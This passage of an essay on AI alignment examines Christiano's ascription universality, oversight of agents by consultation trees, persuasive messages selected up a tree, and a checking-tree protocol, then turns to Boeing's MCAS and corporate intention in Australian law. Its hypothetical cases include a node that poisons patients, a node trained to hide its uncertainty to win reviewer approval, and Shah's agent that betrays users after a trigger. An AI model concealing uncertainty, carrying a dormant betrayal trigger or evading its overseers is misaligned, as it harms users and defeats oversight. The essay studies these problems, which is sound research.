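It would be natural to call one system better informed than another if it is more accurate on every question. Christiano rejects this because nobody could achieve it. Even someone who learns a true fact will almost certainly revise a few of their other estimates in the wrong direction. He instead defines the comparison from the point of view of an observer, whose expectations he writes as 𝔼. One set of beliefs 𝔼¹ dominates another set 𝔼² if this equation holds for any bounded quantity X, whatever "nice" property Φ the two sets turn out to have:

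𝔼[X | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ].

Φ is something the observer learns about the two sets of beliefs. The left side is the observer's estimate of X after learning Φ. The right side is what the observer then expects 𝔼¹'s estimate of X to be. If the two sides are always equal, the observer trusts 𝔼¹ completely, whatever they learn about 𝔼². A property is "nice" if it is simple to define and, roughly, the observer could confirm it by checking finitely many estimates to finite precision.

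For example, suppose some hospitals have many records in pounds, and let X be 1 if a record is in pounds and 0 if it is in kilograms. An estimate of X is then a probability. The tree and one of its leaves each give an estimate for 1,000 records, and the observer expects these results:

| Tree's estimate | Leaf's estimate | Records | Records in pounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 50 | 40 |
| 80% | 10% | 50 | 40 |
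| 10% | 60% | 100 | 10 |
| 10% | 10% | 800 | 80 |

The leaf's estimates are informative on their own. A third of the records it rates at 60% are in pounds, compared with 14% of those it rates at 10%. But the leaf's estimates add no information to the tree's, so the tree's beliefs dominate the leaf's on this question. When the tree's estimate is 10%, 10% of the records are in pounds, whatever the leaf's estimate is.

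Now suppose that 40 of the 100 records in the third row are in pounds, and only 50 of the 800 in the last row. The tree is still right on average, because 90 of the 900 records it rates at 10% are in pounds. But in the third row, where the leaf's estimate is 60%, the true proportion is 40%, so an observer who sees both estimates should no longer trust the tree's. The leaf's estimate contains information that the tree's does not, and the hospitals could not discover this by checking the tree's accuracy alone.

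Dominance also depends on how a system reaches its estimates. Christiano points out that an observer may trust a program that calculates a number but not one that outputs the same number because somebody typed in a lucky guess. So his account of belief requires more than the output reading does, even though it assumes little about minds.

A reader noticed that under this definition, if the observer has thought of a random number, 𝔼¹ must reflect that number too, or the equation fails. The reader suggested requiring only that, once the observer has learned 𝔼¹'s estimate of X, learning more about the two sets of beliefs should not change the observer's own estimate. Christiano gave a counterexample in which the observer knows that the next patient is Ann. The beliefs ascribed to the tree include that Ann weighs 50 kilograms and Ben 90, but not which of them is next, so its estimate of the next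 patient's weight is 70. An observer who learns the tree's belief about Ann's weight will change their estimate to 50. The weaker condition therefore also fails, because the observer has a fact that the tree lacks. Christiano hoped that a better definition would not depend on an observer, but he thought it would require an account of justified belief, which philosophers have long sought without enough success for his purposes.

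### Ascription universality

No single tree can be better informed than every computation, because some computations are far larger. Christiano therefore compares each computation C with a tree A[C], whose size depends on C's complexity. A family of such trees is ascription universal if, for every C, the beliefs we get by asking A[C] dominate the beliefs that any reasonable method ascribes to C. He wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C. One of his targets was for a version of HCH with a budget of kn to dominate the same version with a budget of n, for some constant k > 1. In practical versions, A[C] can also inspect C, for example by looking inside a neural network during training.

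The requirement is demanding because C may work in ways nobody understands. Suppose C searches through simple programs until it finds one that labels photographs well, then runs it on a new photograph. The program may detect a particular curve that usually appears in pictures of dogs. We have reason to trust the program because it labelled earlier photographs well, so the tree needs to know everything the program has detected about the new one. In a harder case, C simulates, atom by atom, a room containing two people, Alice and Bob. If C counts as knowing about Alice and Bob, the tree needs a way to translate facts about atoms into facts about people. Christiano was tentatively optimistic about some of these problems, but thought none of his proposed systems was plausibly universal without additional mechanisms.

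### Why a part could not trick the whole

Christiano believes that the alignment of amplification largely depends on whether HCH is ascription universal. Suppose part of the tree proposes a computer design with a backdoor that an attacker can use to take over the computer. If the backdoor will work, a universal tree knows that it will. If the part instead exploits a flaw in the tree's own reasoning, such as too much optimism about certain projects, the tree knows about the flaw, and if it continues to reason that way, it in some sense endorses doing so. A part may still succeed by luck, through an assumption that the tree considers silly but that turns out to be true, but it has no advantage that an observer could predict.

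In the malicious dosage tree, the node that calculates the dose has the patient's correct weight and chooses 308 milligrams because that amount will injure the patient. Some reasonable method will ascribe to this node the belief that the dose is harmful. If the tree were universal, it would also have this belief, and anyone who asked whether the dose was safe would learn that it was not. No part of the mistaken tree has this belief. But the hospital's staff know that a pound is not a kilogram, and a tree that is universal from their point of view must know this too. So neither tree is universal. An operator who discovered that a tree was not universal would still not know whether to correct a table or remove a node.

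Christiano relies on what the tree knows, although he holds in his essay on alignment that teaching an assistant more about its employer makes it better at helping without making it more aligned. The two positions are compatible because the knowledge and the motive belong to different systems. The tree oversees a new agent in training, and the agent's motives depend on whether the tree notices what the agent is doing. For example, an agent learning to write fiction might copy passages from an obscure book. If the tree does not recognise them, it will reward the agent for plagiarism.

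Christiano's argument about oversight can be written out in a few steps. Let U(a) be how good an action *a* is for the user. The overseer rewards each action according to its own estimate, 𝔼ᴬ[U(a)], and the agent chooses the action with the highest reward. If the agent chooses a₁ over a₂, then

𝔼ᴬ[U(a₁)] ≥ 𝔼ᴬ[U(a₂)].

If the overseer is universal, we trust its estimates whatever we learn about the agent's beliefs. So we should also expect a₁ to be at least as good for the user as a₂.

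### What is left for the top node to intend

No step of this argument involves an intention to help. But somebody has to choose the question the overseer answers, which here is how good an action is for the user. A universal tree used by the bus manufacturer Alder could estimate just as accurately how many orders each action would win.

The top node also has to act on what the tree knows. Suppose the city's tree knows that its cost leaf favours Alder and would report this if asked. Universality prevents the tree from giving a misleading estimate of which buses are the best value, because that question has a true answer, but the tree could still send the city an order form for Alder's buses, because an order form is not an estimate of anything. The need for an intention has therefore moved to the point where the tree acts on what it knows.

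This is still progress, because much less now depends on the intention. The top node no longer has to vouch for the motives of thousands of leaves or understand how they reached their answers. The rest could even be a fixed procedure that lists the possible outputs, uses the tree to rate how good each would be for the user, and returns the best one. On the structural reading, trying to help might consist only of following this procedure. But the result depends on how the question put to the tree is worded, and poor wording could explain why the tree sold the client's house without calling first.

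Distillation creates another gap, because universality covers only what a system can be said to know now. Shah described an agent that behaves well until somebody factors RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. During training, this agent does not plan to betray anyone and cannot really be said to know that it will, so a universal overseer has nothing to discover. Hubinger described a related problem in which training compresses a search for opportunities to betray the user into something like a look-up table. We would not ascribe beliefs to a look-up table, so the model would seem to be hiding nothing. He proposed that the overseer dominate the whole training process, including the search. For Shah's agent, Christiano proposed training against an adversary that looks for situations where the agent would behave unacceptably. This approach is closer to the counterfactual reading than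 to one based on belief.

### Armstrong's objection and a version without "belief"

Armstrong objected that Christiano's method deduces beliefs from outputs. He and Mindermann had shown that preferences cannot be deduced from behaviour without further assumptions, and he argued that Christiano's method has the same weakness. He thought it would be more accurate to speak of "prescribing beliefs", because our interpretation determines what the agent believes. He saw the Spanish speaker and the dishonest person as two examples of a much more general problem.

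The objection has little force against the beliefs ascribed to C. Someone who wants to satisfy an agent's preferences has to choose one interpretation of them, but Christiano does not have to choose one interpretation of C's beliefs, because the tree must be better informed than C on every reasonable interpretation. He was even willing to say that an addition program has beliefs about "what kinds of operations will please God", since beliefs ascribed under an absurd interpretation are no harder to dominate. C is hard to dominate only because it can do work that makes its beliefs accurate.

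Christiano does interpret the tree itself in only one way, by taking its answers at face value. But if the tree lied, an informed observer would not trust its answers, and the tree would fail to dominate C. The definition therefore requires a kind of honesty without mentioning any wish to be honest. Armstrong's point is stronger against the word "reasonable". If our list of methods omits the one that would have shown what the malicious node knew, the tree can pass the test without knowing what that node knew. Deciding which methods to include requires a judgement about what counts as knowledge, which looks much like the normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said an observer needs.

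A researcher working under Hubinger's guidance later rewrote the definition without the word "belief", which Christiano had used 60 times and not always in the same sense. The new version refers to "action-shaping intelligible information", meaning facts that a sentence can express and that help determine what a system does. It needs a causal condition to exclude facts that have no effect on the system's actions, but does not supply one. The rewrite is more cumbersome, and it is vague about causes where the original was vague about what counts as "reasonable". But it keeps the idea of dominance, which suggests that the safety argument does not need beliefs in the ordinary sense.

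### Quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers similarly proposes that we can understand the models we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes something if its behavior can be interpreted, under an appropriate scheme, as believing it, and quasi-desires work the same way. Interpretivist philosophers offer this definition as a theory of belief itself, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term and leaves open whether language models have real beliefs.

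Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds the "quasi-" terms useful because they let us say that Claude seems to quasi-believe in the importance of animal welfare without ascribing "true" human beliefs to it. An operator might not need to know more than a system's quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. If a tree quasi-believes that a dose is dangerous and quasi-desires to give it, the operator has enough reason to turn it off.

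It is hard to find out which quasi-desires the tree has. A quasi-desire depends only on behaviour, so two dosage trees that would give the same answers to every question have the same quasi-desires. The scheme of interpretation must determine whether both trees quasi-desire to cure everyone or to injure some patients. Christiano's methods can do better because they allow us to examine a tree's workings and its individual nodes.

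It is also unclear whether a tree would be a quasi-agent. Chalmers argues that the thing we talk to is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than the model or the hardware that runs it. Each call to a copy in a tree is a separate conversation, so a tree of 127 nodes would contain 127 quasi-agents, with no single conversation connecting them. Jonathan Birch has argued that there is no continuous mind to identify with a character in a conversation, because several models may take part in producing it. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that such a character could still plausibly have a mind. If they are right, being spread over many copies does not prevent a tree from having aims. But the models behind a character continue a single conversation, while a leaf sees only its own question,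 so the case for a tree having aims would need a further argument.

### Ideas that spread through honest people

Christiano also wants the tree to dominate beliefs that do not belong to any node. He expects some ideas in a large enough group of people to spread because they are good at spreading, and the result may have beliefs of its own. Selection among the people in a very large HCH, perhaps 10¹⁰⁰ of them, could be much stronger than the evolutionary selection that produced humans.

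The AI safety researcher John Wentworth described a possible case in which a node far down the tree ignores its question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know X, with an argument for X. If the argument is gripping enough, the node above passes it on, and so does the next. In a very large tree, many such messages compete for attention on the way up, so the ones that reach the top have been selected for persuasiveness many times, even if every node is well-intentioned and trying its best.

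A small bias at each step can leave the top node with mostly false warnings. Suppose each honest node passes on a dull warning half the time and a gripping one 90% of the time. After nine steps, a dull warning has a 0.2% chance of reaching the top and a gripping one has a 39% chance. If the dull warnings are true and the gripping ones false, and the leaves produce 50 dull warnings for every gripping one, the top node will still receive about four false warnings for every true one.

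Wentworth argued more generally that trees of people would have the same problems as human bureaucracies. Dai objected that people in real institutions have different interests and that their labour is expensive, while neither is true of HCH. Most economic theories of why organisations are inefficient assume that their members want different things. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who basically shared a goal, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant described a shared house during the pandemic whose residents spent hours each week negotiating rules, until they replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for each microcovid, a one-in-a-million chance of infection. They trusted each other to report honestly, but a price was still the quickest way to tell people what their actions cost others.

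Dai answered that this kind of work matters less to a tree with unlimited free labour, which seems right. Without it, the tree would only be worse at its job, which is a benign failure. But free labour does not prevent the selection of ideas, because more nodes produce more messages to select from. Shared goals do not prevent it either, since the nodes in the example above all have the same goal.

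The readings disagree about this case. On the counterfactual reading, the tree is not trying to help when it sends up the alarm, because it would have sent the same alarm if X had been false. Yet any node would have stopped the message if it had known that. On the structural reading, the process selects for persuasiveness, but no part represents persuasiveness as a goal. Christiano counts this kind of selection as a possible malign pressure, which stretches "actively optimizing for something bad" to cover a process that nobody is carrying out. However, in discussing evolution, he had also warned against treating what a selection process favours as the aim of what it produces.

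Universality offers a way to handle the case without deciding what the alarm is trying to do. We can interpret the message *as if* it were trying to spread and "believed" that urgency works on its readers. A tree that dominated this belief would know that the message had reached the top because it was gripping. But a message need not contain any model of its readers. It may have been a lucky guess, selected by the competition between messages. The tree would therefore have to dominate the entire competition, which may be as large as the tree itself.

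Christiano proposed using a larger tree to check a smaller one. The larger tree receives a transcript of all the questions and answers, treats it as untrusted, and looks for the best argument that something is wrong with it. It then judges whether, given this argument, the transcript is a problem. It runs the check three times and returns a blank instead of the answer if the majority find a problem. Suppose the smaller tree becomes malign with probability ε, and the checking tree, which needs k times the budget, does so with probability kε. If the checks fail independently, a malign answer gets through only when at least two fail, which has a probability of roughly k²ε². If ε is one in a million and k is 10, that is a few chances in ten billion.

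The same researcher who removed "belief" from the definition illustrated the check with a parable. A trusted tree that works on social welfare proposes turning everyone's skin blue, because this scores higher on its measures than any of its earlier proposals. A council of humans thinks of a plausible reason for the plan and approves it, with terrible results. In a second version, a checking system searches medical data and literature for reasons against the plan and stops it after four people have turned blue. The mistake is benign because the tree was not trying to cause harm, and the checking system can work without information about what the tree was trying to do. One reader asked how this was better than telling the human overseers to be careful. The checking system would have to draw on more knowledge than the overseers have, but the researcher conceded that it barely existed as a design.

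The assumption that the checks fail independently is weakest for persuasive ideas. In HCH, the three checks use copies of the same person who passed the message up the tree, and a message that has already convinced thousands of copies is likely to convince more. Treating the message as untrusted should help, and so should dividing it into pieces too small to persuade anyone. Wentworth expected copies of himself to watch for such messages, but he distrusted his own confidence. He thought most people believe that a society of their own copies would avoid the failures of existing societies, and that most of them are probably wrong.

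## The Boeing 737 MAX control software and function as design purpose

In July 2026 a writer on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI alignment, argued that the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on Boeing's 737 MAX was an aligned system that had already killed people. This flight control software pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. In 2018 and 2019 MCAS acted on false sensor readings, and two aircraft crashed. The writer concluded that MCAS met Christiano's definition of alignment because it was trying to do what its designers intended and failed only because its information was false.

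MCAS had no mind, so the claim makes sense only on a functional reading. The natural one is the design-purpose reading, which holds that a system is trying to do what its makers built it to do. MCAS is a good test of this reading because it is much simpler than a consultation tree, its makers recorded its purpose, and official investigators have studied both the software and its designers.

### What the software did

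A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, is too steep. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they changed how it handled at steep angles. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, gives Boeing's reasons for adding the MCAS software. The aircraft had to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training, and it had to pass a rule about how heavy the controls feel near a stall. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small adjustable wing at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any one flight.

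The day before the first crash, a mechanic in Bali fitted a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS activated 12 times in the 3 minutes 40 seconds before the crew cut the electric power to the stabiliser and flew on safely. They did not record this in the maintenance log. The following morning, the same aircraft took off with another crew as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after MCAS activated four times, killing 157.

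According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, Ethiopia's investigators cited MCAS's repeated nose-down commands, triggered by false sensor data, in their probable cause finding. In NTSB (2023), the American accident investigators complained that the Ethiopian investigation had paid too little attention to how the people involved performed. The dispute is partly about whether to examine only the machine or also the crew.

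### What the designers knew

Investigators found that Boeing engineers had discussed faulty sensor data before the crashes, which contradicts the LessWrong writer's claim that the crashes were not exactly the designers' fault because MCAS had met a particularly unlikely situation. The most detailed account of the designers is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 another asked what would happen if the sensor data were faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS "shuts down immediately". At a meeting a week later, participants discussed false high readings and concluded that no redesign was needed.

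Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors and could move the stabiliser only once per activation, and the pilot could override it by pulling back on the stick. The chief project engineer of the 737 MAX approved that plane's version without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

KNKT is gentler, saying that its findings do not imply blame, that false readings were infrequent, and that the single-sensor design met all certification requirements. But it also says that MCAS was "not a fail-safe design" and that Boeing should have foreseen sensor failures, having recorded 25 false stall warnings on 737s in 17 years, most of them due to these sensors. From the one failure on Lion Air's aircraft, KNKT estimated a rate of about one per million flight hours. The rules allowed ten times the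 estimated rate for a failure with "major" effects, which is how Boeing had classified an unwanted activation, but only a tenth of the estimated rate for a "hazardous" one. If the estimate is right, MCAS would receive false data about eight times a year in a fleet of 4,000 aircraft each flying 2,000 hours a year. A designer should expect such failures even though one is unlikely on any given flight.

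None of this refutes the claim that MCAS was aligned, because an aligned assistant may have a careless employer. But it does undermine the claim that the software did exactly what its designers wanted, since one of Boeing's engineers expected it to do the opposite.

### Redrawing the boundary

One of the three objections the writer considered was that MCAS is not an AI. The reply was that engineers could have used a neural network for the same job. That is true, but a network would have learned its rule from examples and might have learned something its makers did not intend, whereas Boeing's engineers wrote the rule themselves. Another reader objected that on this usage a car is also an aligned system that kills people. The design-purpose reading does seem to have that consequence, and it makes it very easy for a machine to count as "trying to help".

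A better objection was that the aircraft as a whole was misaligned. The writer agreed, and said the same of any system that included the faulty sensor, but held that MCAS itself was still aligned. The writer concluded that putting an aligned AI into a misaligned system can be lethal. As with the well-meaning human and the oracle, whether the system counts as aligned depends on which components it is taken to include.

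The remaining objection was that the designers, looking back, would have wanted MCAS to ignore the false data, so MCAS itself was misaligned. The writer replied that this confuses trying to do what people want with actually doing it. That answers an objection based on hindsight, but Boeing wrote its requirements before the crashes. One was that MCAS "shall not interfere with dive recovery", and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that MCAS failed to meet this requirement on both flights. So the boundary matters even for the software alone, because the answer to the objection depends on whether "MCAS" means the rule in the computer or the thing the requirements describe.

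| What counts as the system | Did it do what its makers built it to do? |
|---|---|
| The rule that turns a sensor reading into a stabiliser movement | yes |
| MCAS as its written requirements describe it | no, it interfered with recovery from a dive |
| MCAS together with the sensor | no, it lowered a nose that was not too high |
| The aircraft and its crew | no |

The writer also changed whose wishes count. Christiano's definition refers to what the operator wants, and the aircraft's operators were the pilots, who wanted the nose up and could only signal this through the controls. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted an electric nose-down command. KNKT explains that Boeing had to disable this feature while MCAS was operating because MCAS could not have worked otherwise. Pilots could also raise the nose with a switch on the column, but MCAS could act again five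 seconds after they released it. An assistant who keeps buying apples after being told twenty times to stop is no longer making an honest mistake about what the person wants. On the counterfactual reading, then, MCAS responded to its sensor but hardly at all to the pilots it was supposed to help.

### Functions as effects of selection

The design-purpose reading needs some account of what a thing is for, preferably one that does not bring a mind back in. Philosophers of biology have worked on this because hearts and kidneys seem to have purposes that nobody gave them. In "Functions" (1973), Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z when two conditions hold:

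- X is there because it does Z.
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because hearts pump, so pumping is the function and the noise is a side effect. The formula also covers artefacts, because a designer's choice can explain why a part is there. Wright discusses a windscreen-washer switch that is defective when it leaves the factory. Its function is still to operate the washer, even though it has never done so.

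Ruth Millikan made the history explicit in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). On her account, a thing's proper function is whatever its ancestors did that explains why they kept being copied. Most sperm never reach an egg, yet reaching one is their function, because there would be no sperm today if some had not. Tools get their functions from the purposes of the people who make them. The past therefore sets a standard that the present thing may fail to meet, so a thing can be in error without having a mind. The output reading has no such standard because it relies only on the thing's record.

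Millikan also allows that a part may fail because it is defective or because, though sound, it lacks the conditions in which its predecessors functioned. On Lion Air's aircraft, the replacement sensor was defective, while the rule in the computer was sound but lacked an accurate reading. This is close to the LessWrong writer's position, and it gives a defensible sense to the idea that MCAS made a mistake without being at fault.

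Whether a system has malfunctioned depends on how we describe its function. A much-discussed example is the frog, which snaps at small dark moving things. In a pond these are usually flies, but a frog will also swallow lead pellets that an experimenter sends past it. Karen Neander held that the frog's visual system is then working properly, because its function is to detect small dark moving things. Millikan held that the snap has failed, because its function is to catch food. Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot settle which description is right, because in the pond the frogs that caught small dark things and the frogs that caught flies were the same frogs.

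The function of MCAS can also be described in two ways. It could be to lower the nose when the sensor reads high, in which case MCAS worked perfectly on both flights, or to lower the nose when the nose *is* high, in which case it failed. The two descriptions agree on every flight with a good sensor. The design documents favour the second, because they set requirements for how the aircraft should fly as well as for how the computer should respond to a sensor reading. A training process leaves no such documents. If the correct answer and the answer a reviewer would approve were the same throughout training, the history of selection does not show whether the model's function is to give correct answers or approved ones.

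### Functions as contributions

In "Functional Analysis" (1975), Robert Cummins proposed that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. He thought it was a mistake to explain functions by asking why a thing is there. To explain how a factory can produce cars, for example, we break the work into simpler tasks and say which station does each. The explanation doesn't depend on who installed the stations or why.

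The function of a part then depends on which capacity we want to explain. MCAS has the function of lowering the nose at steep angles if we want to explain how the 737 MAX can handle like an older 737. If we want to explain how the plane can dive into the sea after one sensor fails, the function of MCAS is to turn the false reading into a movement of the tail. Safety engineers deliberately do this second kind of analysis when they draw a fault tree, working back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Boeing did not draw one for unwanted activations of MCAS because it had classified their effects as only "major", and that classification did not require one.

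Cummins's account is useful to an investigator, but it does little to help the design-purpose reading explain error. On his definition, a part has a function only if it can make its contribution. A heart that cannot pump does not have the function of pumping in that body, so it is hard to say what it is failing to do. We can compare it with healthy hearts or with what its owner needs, but then the standard comes from outside the analysis.

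### Malfunction and malice

Selected functions give us a standard, but we still need to test whether they can distinguish a mistake from a malign failure. The builders' purpose cannot distinguish them in the hospitals' two dosage trees, because by that standard the leaf with the false conversion table and the node that poisons patients are both just malfunctioning.

We could instead judge each part by what training selected it for. Suppose the hospitals train two versions of a node on 1,000 questions and keep the one whose answers reviewers approve more often. Both versions have low confidence in 100 of their answers. One discloses this, and the other looks for wording that will hide it. Reviewers approve 95% of answers that sound confident and 60% of those that express doubt, so the candid version gets 915 approvals and the other gets 950. The hospitals keep the version that hides its uncertainty.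 When it later talks a doctor into a dangerous dose, it fails to do what the builders wanted but does what training selected it for. By Wright's formula, the concealment is there because it wins approval, so winning approval is its function.

This suggests the rule that a mistake fails by both standards, while a malign failure fails the builders' purpose but fulfils the one training selected for. The rule classifies the concealing node correctly, but it can also count a mistake as malign or a malign failure as a mistake. As an example of the first error, suppose the reviewers believe that a pound is a kilogram and reject every correct dose for a patient weighed in pounds. Training will then favour the leaf with the false table. The leaf does what training selected it to do and the patients get overdoses, but nothing in the tree is working against them.

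The opposite case is Rohin Shah's agent, which behaves well until somebody factors a particular very large number and then betrays its users. Its disposition to betray them had no effect during training, so selection did not act on it. The disposition was a by-product of something else, like the noise the heart makes. The betrayal would be malign but would fulfil no selected function, so the rule would either class it as a mistake or fail to classify it. Somebody using Cummins's kind of analysis could find the part responsible if they thought to ask what the agent would do once the number had been factored. But the same kind of analysis, applied to the overdoses, would pick out the leaf's false table in the same way as it would the poisoner.

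## An Australian college and the intention of a company

Courts often have to decide whether an organisation blundered or preyed on people. In a company, as in a consultation tree, many members each do a small part of the work and the people at the top see mostly summaries. Judges must rule even if the idea of a company's intention is obscure, so they have developed tests for it. Several judges discussed one such test in the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). The company in that case had protected its customers from a known danger and then removed the protection.

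### What the college changed

Productivity Partners traded as Captain Cook College and sold online diploma courses to students who paid with a government loan. The government paid the fees directly to the college, and the student then owed the government the fees plus 20%. The debt arose immediately after the "census date" for each unit of study. The college recruited students through agents, who earned commission only if the student was still enrolled on that date.

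Some agents enrolled people who did not understand that they were taking on a debt, or who lacked the literacy or computer access to do the course. The Federal Court of Australia found that the college knew of this risk and that the risk "regularly materialised". The law firm Sprintlaw describes two controls the college used against it. Staff phoned students about 48 hours after receiving their enrolment to check that they understood the loan and could take the course. Before the census date, the college also withdrew students who were unsuitable, disengaged or unreachable.

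From 7 September to 18 December 2015, the college no longer made the checking call itself or withdrew absent students. Agents could place the call to the college instead. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Productivity Partners Pty Ltd* (2021), the trial judge compared the new system with the old one and concluded that the college had weakened its safeguards "in order to increase enrolments".

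The college's monthly income from the loan scheme rose from A$326,125 in August to about A$18.9 million in December, according to YourLifeChoices' *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*. *Captain Cook College, Site Group and Blake Wills to pay total penalties*, an announcement by the regulator, the ACCC, reports about 5,500 affected students with debts of over A$60 million, or roughly A$11,000 each. The Federal Court later ordered the college to pay A$20 million for unconscionable conduct.

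The income figures probably overstate the effect of removing the controls alone. According to the law professor Elise Bant, about half the students withdrew before the census date while the controls operated. If all of them had stayed, the college's income would have doubled, but it rose 58-fold. The rest of the increase must have come from additional enrolments or the timing of the census dates. Agents may well have enrolled more people because nobody was checking, but the two monthly figures cannot show how many.

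Blake Wills was chief operating officer of the college's parent company, Site, and acting chief executive of the college from November 2015 to January 2016. The court decided his appeal, *Wills v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission & Ors* (2024), together with the college's, and dismissed both. It held that the college's system was unconscionable under Australian consumer law, and that Wills had knowingly taken part because he knew the essential facts that made it so. He did not have to know that a court would find it unconscionable. The court then attributed his knowledge and conduct to Site, which made Site liable too.

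### Three ways to find a company's state of mind

The college argued that it had not intended the agents' misconduct. To assess that argument, a court needs a way to attribute intentions to a company.

Courts have traditionally attributed a state of mind to a company by finding a senior individual who is its "directing mind and will" and treating that person's state of mind as the company's. This is how Site became liable through Wills. The method works well for a small firm with one owner but badly for a large one. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a British supermarket overcharged a customer for washing powder because the shop's manager had failed to check the shelves. The House of Lords held that the manager was too junior for his failure to count as the company's. The rule also gives senior people a reason to avoid finding out what their staff are doing.

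A court can instead add up what the employees know. In 1987 an American appeals court allowed a jury to do this for the Bank of New England, which had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. Suppose one clerk at a college knows that a student has never answered the telephone, and another knows that the college has billed the government for her. By this method, the college knows that it has billed for an absent student, although neither clerk knows this. The method therefore tends to turn failures of communication into guilty knowledge. It also does not supply a purpose, because neither clerk has one that concerns the whole transaction.

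The third method is to look at the company's systems. In *Catching the Corporate Conscience*, Bant proposed a model she calls "systems intentionality", in which a company's state of mind is manifest in its systems, policies and practices. The three methods give different results when honest staff carry out a harmful design, and when one dishonest employee corrupts a harmless design.

| Method | Honest staff, harmful design, senior managers unaware | Harmless design, one junior saboteur |
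|---|---|---|
| Directing individual | no guilty intention | no guilty intention |
| Adding up knowledge | knowledge of the harm, but no purpose | the company knows what the saboteur knows |
| Systems | the design can manifest a guilty intention | a mistake, unless the company lets it continue |

### Systems intentionality

Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, explains the model with a cake recipe. If we watch a cook follow the recipe, we can tell that the cook means to bake a cake without reading anyone's mind. The cook must also know roughly what the steps are, or the cake would be a lucky accident. It doesn't matter if a food processor beats the eggs, or if a helper beats them out of spite, wrongly believing that this will ruin the cake, as long as the helper follows the recipe.

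A company has no mind apart from its systems. Unlike a cook with a recipe, it cannot fall back on memory or intuition, and its staff come and go. Bant therefore says that these systems "manifest" the company's state of mind, meaning that they both reveal and constitute it. This makes the model a functional account of intention in the full sense, because there is no hidden corporate mind that the evidence might misrepresent.

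Bant distinguishes between general and specific intention. A company always intends its system in the general sense, because running a system is deliberate conduct. Whether it specifically intends a particular result depends on features of the system, including steps the company left out, the default settings of its software, how it pays people and how it handles complaints.

The model suits composite systems because it separates the aims of the members from the aim of the whole. Bant applies it to governments as well as companies. In *Rethinking Public Responsibility*, she considers Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used automated calculations to demand repayment of welfare benefits. Ministers and senior officials pleaded mistake, ignorance and incompetence, but Bant argues that the organisation's state of mind was still culpable.

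In the malicious dosage tree, the node that poisons patients departs from the procedure the hospitals adopted, so it is like a relative who sabotages the cake mixture. On Bant's model, the hospitals have made a mistake, even though one part of their system is malicious. Bant also denies that an automated system is itself an agent and attributes the intention to the company that uses it. Her model therefore identifies what the hospitals intend by running the tree, and we need a further argument to say that the tree intends anything.

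### How far the judges accepted it

Seven judges heard the appeals. Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot wrote a joint judgment, and the other five wrote separately. Only Justices Gordon and Edelman discussed corporate intention at length in these terms, and both cited Bant's work.

Justice Gordon came closest to adopting the model. She wrote that "[c]orporations 'think' and act through systems" and that systems are "inherently purposive". She accepted that a system may develop gradually as a practice, without formal approval. She concluded that the college had geared its new enrolment process to maximise profit, necessarily at the students' expense.

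Justice Edelman reached a similar result more cautiously. He referred to systems that a company builds with the authority of the senior people who control it. Bant worries that a narrow reading of this wording would send courts back to looking for guilty individuals. Edelman also wrote that the law treats a company as having an intention "as though the system, as a construct, were a natural person", which leaves open whether the company really has one.

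The position of two other judges is less clear. Bant considers it "arguable" that Justices Steward and Beech-Jones endorsed Justice Gordon's analysis. In *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, Cheong says more firmly that they supported the relevant reasoning. By Cheong's count, four of the seven judges accepted some version of the approach, though not all accepted the same one. Neither writer names the other three as supporters.

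The court's official summary explains the decision by the known risks and the missing controls, and does not mention the theory. So YourLifeChoices describes Justice Gordon's reasoning better than it does the court's decision when it reports that the High Court found that corporations think and act directly through their systems. In her academic article, Bant herself calls the endorsement "partial and constrained".

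The law at issue also did not require the judges to settle every question about intention. According to the law firm Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability*, if a company set up its system in a way that created a foreseeable risk, and the risk materialised, it is irrelevant whether the company intended it to. The case is therefore stronger authority for judging companies by their systems than for any particular definition of corporate intention.

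### Mistake or purpose

Suppose a cook claims to be following a cake recipe but produces pancakes. The cook could have left out a step by accident, but Bant would start from the recipe the cook actually followed, which looks like one for pancakes, and require the cook to prove the mistake. If the cook makes pancakes every week and changes nothing, the claim of a mistake becomes very hard to believe.

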